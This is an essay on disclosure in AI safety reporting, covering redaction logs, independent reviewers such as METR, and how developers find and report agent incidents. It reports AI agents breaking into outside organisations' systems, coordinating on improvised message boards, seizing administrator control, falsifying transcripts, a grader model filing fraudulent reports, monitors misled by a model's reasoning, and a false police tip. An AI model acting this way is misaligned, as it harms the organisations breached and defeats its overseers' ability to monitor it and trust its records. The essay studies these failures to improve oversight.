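A redaction log lists every removal so a reader knows what to ask about. The log for the imaginary hacking report might look like this.

| Place | Length | Reason | Neutral description | Date to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2, after paragraph 3 | 180 words | Public safety | Steps the model took to enter the network | When the software's maker fixes the flaw |
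| Section 4.2, results table | One row | Trade secret | Result of a test with internal tools | December 2027 |
| Section 6.1, paragraph 2 | One number | Trade secret | Computing power used in training | December 2027 |
| Appendix B | Three names | Personal data | Contractors who scored the tests | None |

The second entry shows that the eleventh test exists without disclosing its result. An official who sees the entry can ask why that result is a trade secret when the other ten are not.

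American courts have required something similar since 1973. That year, after a law professor named Robert Vaughn requested reports from a federal agency, an appeals court ordered the agency to list what it was withholding and justify each item. Agencies still prepare these lists, known as Vaughn indexes, and a judge can read the documents in private if a list isn't convincing.

In EU proceedings against a developer, the Commission can require whoever supplied a document to justify each claim of confidentiality and to provide a redacted version with a short description of each removal. If the supplier doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This gives suppliers a good incentive to comply, and a similar rule would be useful for the public summaries of Model Reports.

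METR has published a much simpler list of redactions. After its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato explained that METR had left out details of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of these omissions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list doesn't show where the omissions were or how long they were, but it gave readers more information than just stating that METR had redacted something.

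A regulator that holds the full text can check every entry in the redaction log. If a report has 300 redactions and each takes ten minutes to check, one official needs 50 hours, far less than she would need to check a test log. She should also run an ordinary comparison program on the full and published versions, which will find any change that the redaction log omits.

Where no official holds the full text, as in California, the developer could print a hash of it in the public version. If the Attorney General obtained the full text four years later, she could use the hash to check that the developer hadn't altered it. The developer should add a long random string to the full text before calculating the hash. Otherwise, if it had redacted only one number, an outsider could find that number by trying values until the hash matched.

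A log can also lead developers to remove less. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August 2026 risk report and published the model's criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was unusually informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. A Claude model is not an independent reviewer of Anthropic, but the company called the criticisms fair.

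### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the hidden material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction in place, so that readers could be confident the redactions didn't affect other parts of the text.

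METR made the more important discovery by asking about things that weren't in the report. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging the most the model could do on its own. Anthropic replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

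METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, raises only minor objections to five redactions. METR would have worded one of the stated reasons differently, and thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Private messages also gave METR some information that was in neither version of the report. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included that information, so its approval of the five redactions doesn't cover those omissions.

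The next report METR reviewed had no marked redactions in the section it read, where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold, which concerned whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. The missing answer doesn't change the argument much, but readers couldn't have learned of it from the report's redactions, since the section had none marked.

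The public and private versions of the August 2026 report described AI's effect on research speed differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public version described a significant speedup, but one of less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may well be correct, but many readers would take it to mean a factor well below two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A redaction log would not have revealed this unless it also listed changes of wording.

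### Whether reviewers can explain what they found

Reviewers who have read secret evidence often can't show it to anyone else, so the public has to take their word for it. For example, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes the secrecy a bigger problem, because other specialists might have interpreted it differently.

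Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors speed up too, and so increase the danger METR is worried about. This is a serious argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence to a regulator with a legal duty to keep it secret.

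Reviewers can at least say how much their conclusions depend on what they can't show. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader can therefore check the reasoning in the four-company report more fully than the reasoning about acceleration.

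That works only if the company can't suppress the review. When METR reviewed the two reports on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could veto publication of the reviews. But it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. Under the access terms announced in October 2026, Anthropic has no such veto, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators have fewer rights. Reuters describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

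A second reviewer with the same access could also check the first one's reasoning without making any of the evidence public. She would have to be free to publish her disagreement, and it would help if the regulator, rather than the developer, chose her.

Britain's inspection of equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, suggests that secret reviews can inform the public. From 2010, staff with government clearance examined Huawei's source code at a centre in Banbury that the company paid for. A board led by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency published a report every year. In 2018 and 2019 the board wrote that it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks, and it described poor software engineering without printing the code. It also reported that the inspectors couldn't be sure the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The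 board could therefore explain publicly why the check might be incomplete without revealing Huawei's secrets.

The developer can publish some of the evidence later. An attack becomes harmless once everyone has fixed the flaw, and a training method may be worth little to competitors after two or three years. If the developer published a hash of the full text at the start, anyone could later check that the released text matches what the reviewer read, and judge whether her conclusions were justified.

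## Whether developers know everything they are supposed to report

A reviewer who reads every redacted passage still learns only what the developer knew when it wrote the document. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got into other organisations' computers during testing, and the companies testing them often found out weeks or months later. If OpenAI had sent a regulator an honest list of its incidents at the end of June, the list would probably have left out the June 19 break-in at an Australian government website, because OpenAI's first known record of it dates from August.

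### How long the companies took to find out

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When a government heard | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 8 to 13 | July 19 to 20 | By July 16, from Hugging Face | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
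| OpenAI's list of 19 cases | January to October 6, mostly May and June | Often months later | No single date | In stages up to mid-October |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April onwards | July 24 | No date given | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | No date given | September 9 |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About two months later | October 9 |

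The column on governments has the most gaps. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent incident reports to the AI Office, but ECO gives no dates for the reports.

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into Australia's Medicare portal and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team documented this by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. These dates are in Australian time and come mostly from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's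 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to tell Australia. A deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the second period. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27, which was 69 days after the break-in.

Australian agencies had not detected the intrusion, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, so Australia had no record of its own to compare with OpenAI's account. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister's complaint about the delay and OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

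Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced it and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research machines. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

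Some OpenAI employees had seen parts of the problem much earlier. On May 26 an internal team observed an agent using the internet without permission and taking part in a message board that agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. On June 27 an alert led staff to a similar board and to the hacking test behind it, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. After discovering on July 5 that agents had taken administrator control of the store, staff took it offline and made repairs. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents got onto the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

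It is hard to say what OpenAI "knew" on July 1. Several employees knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not appreciate its significance. If one of those leaders had signed a disclosure that day, she could have left the board out in good faith. The company also lacked a reliable inventory of its models. Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack by July 23, then found another version still in use on July 29.

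Companies rely partly on AI models to detect bad behaviour by other models, and the monitoring models can fail too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. The model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag this. In an October 6 case, the grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. Outside testers also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations.

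### Searches that miss cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on July 23 and had found three cases by the next day. In the worst, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. On July 27, Anthropic told the two affected organisations it could reach, and neither had noticed anything.

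Anthropic wrote on July 30 that the earliest incidents dated to April. That was wrong, though apparently an honest mistake. The AI agents it used to search for the relevant transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, had missed a set in which the model had internet access. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August because it was assembling material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents, which had not yet begun. They included a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems.

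Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its hacking tests. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four cases again is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like, and an unknown case might look different. Random sampling would have been impractical. The four cases involved seven runs, so Anthropic would have had to read about 167 million of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those runs.

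A model used to search for misconduct by models can be misled by the reasoning it reads. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have caught the earlier incidents. They would have missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor was misled by this reasoning too.

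The search's result also depended on how serious an incident had to be to count. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further cases on real websites. In most of them, a model had worked around a restriction. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported. Anthropic's statement about the 481 million transcripts can still be true if the tip was less serious than a break-in, but a regulator who took the statement to mean there were no other incidents would have been wrong.

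### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside check of any of these incidents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. The three also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

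OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

METR also checked whether OpenAI had given it all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, but the first search had found only about a fifth of the final collection.

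To test the larger collection, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This worked because the agents had created the board themselves, which gave METR a record that didn't depend on how OpenAI had selected the transcripts.

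Even so, many transcripts had small gaps. When an agent's software environment restarted, the record of its recent actions could disappear, and some transcripts ended early for unknown reasons. METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The agents had also tampered with some records. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out better-hidden ones. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, some agents had gained administrator control of the system holding it. METR thought these agents probably hadn't deleted messages, but couldn't rule it out. Auditors usually worry about employees altering the logs, but when they investigate an AI agent, they also have to consider whether the agent altered them.

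OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions that METR could investigate. METR did not examine the message boards from May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. It could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. It also could not check OpenAI's report, which it had not seen before publication.

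The transcripts were so long that METR had to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made errors, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR also had to consider whether the model might describe those agents too favourably or even mislead the investigators. METR saw no specific sign of lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

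OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's text, but METR stated that the text notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time. It said this affected some of its judgement calls, but that it stands by its conclusions.

METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Its agreement with Anthropic, which lasts eight weeks and can be extended, comes closer to that. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. This should be a better test of completeness, because METR can look for cases that Anthropic has not already identified.

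### Known cases that a company leaves out

OpenAI's public list of 19 cases may not be a full count. The four cases it added in mid-October all happened in June, and Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it on June 26, but OpenAI did not discover this until September.

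When OpenAI introduced a disclosure framework on September 16, it admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Under the framework, it gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour, meaningful changes in known kinds and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It never promised to list everything. The criteria are sensible for researchers who want to learn from the cases but less useful to a regulator who wants to know how often something happens, because OpenAI may never disclose the tenth break-in of a familiar kind.

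Other figures suggest that the list leaves out many incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. One case can affect many organisations, so this doesn't contradict the list of 19. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped their bounds. Most of these are presumably minor, but outsiders can't check how the companies sorted them.

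The clearest example of a company leaving out something it knew involves a German-language wiki about coding. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki to communicate since mid-May and had reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and had not disclosed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the company's explanation that the case resembled others it had already shared. OpenAI also said it was past time to define standards for disclosing such incidents.

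The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, exposed the case by searching the public web for traces of agents. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had identified 12 more affected websites, where the agents again seemed to be OpenAI's. Public searches are a cheap source of outside evidence, but they work only where agents leave visible traces, so they would miss an agent that quietly copies files from a private server. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

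### Whether incidents in testing count

Companies and regulators also disagree about which incidents the law covers. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, experts think the AI Act's exemption for work on models before release covers these incidents, although it excludes testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market.

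The experts' reading of the text is better for a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned trial better than an escape, even though an escaped agent does act in the real world. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and over Claude Opus 4.7, because a test is harder to describe as happening before release if the same model is already on the market.

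If the exemption applies, a developer could omit the Hugging Face break-in from its incident reports to the AI Office, and the reports would still be legally complete. The Commission could settle much of the argument by publishing guidance, though a court might later disagree.

American law has a similar gap. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right about most of the events, because California's SB 53 counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. But SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could argue that agents faking their records meet that test. OpenAI could reply that, as METR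 found, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than its staff.

In November 2026, Virkkunen complained that the Commission lacked an overall picture of incidents despite the reports it had received, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she also said that companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had had incidents. Uuk reports that she warned such incidents often cross borders and are likely to recur.

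When the Commission first reads about a case in a newspaper, it can't immediately tell whether the company hadn't found it, had found it but thought the law didn't cover it, or had hidden it. Incident reports would help more if companies had to say when they discovered an incident as well as when it happened, and which logs they had searched, for which months and for what signs. A statement like this from Anthropic in July would have listed the transcripts it had searched, and a regulator could have asked about the others.

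### What the incidents mean for the four views

Penalties might have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the Medicare break-in and its email to Australia. They might also have led OpenAI to disclose the German wiki case, which it knew about. They would have done less about the 54 days before August 12, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The law could instead penalise companies for failing to keep logs or search them. But fining Anthropic for the old cases it found would give every developer a reason not to look for its own. A regulator also has to establish that the law covers test incidents before it fines anyone for omitting one.

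The case for auditors is stronger. METR's check of 100 messages shows that an outsider can trace an AI developer's records, and Anthropic found its fourth case because it had to prepare material for an outsider. An auditor visiting OpenAI in early July could have found the June 27 alert and asked why nobody had stopped the test. But the company's incident records apparently didn't mention the Medicare break-in yet, so she would have had to search the transcripts herself to find it. A yearly audit might also have come too late to help Australia.

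Government testers found some cases themselves. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute revealed 19 events in which agents overstepped their limits, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in the test it reported on August 4. Government testing can therefore cause incidents as well as reveal them. The OpenAI case is a better argument for placing officials inside companies with access to security alerts, since someone from outside the team might have challenged the June 27 decision.

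These incidents are the hardest for supporters of narrower disclosure to address, because a fixed list of reportable events would probably not have included agents leaving each other notes in a software store. But they are right that nobody can use tens of thousands of incident reports. At ten minutes each, 30,000 reports would take 5,000 hours to read. A regulator could ask for full reports on the serious cases and a count of the rest, then check the company's sorting by choosing and reviewing a sample of the rest itself.
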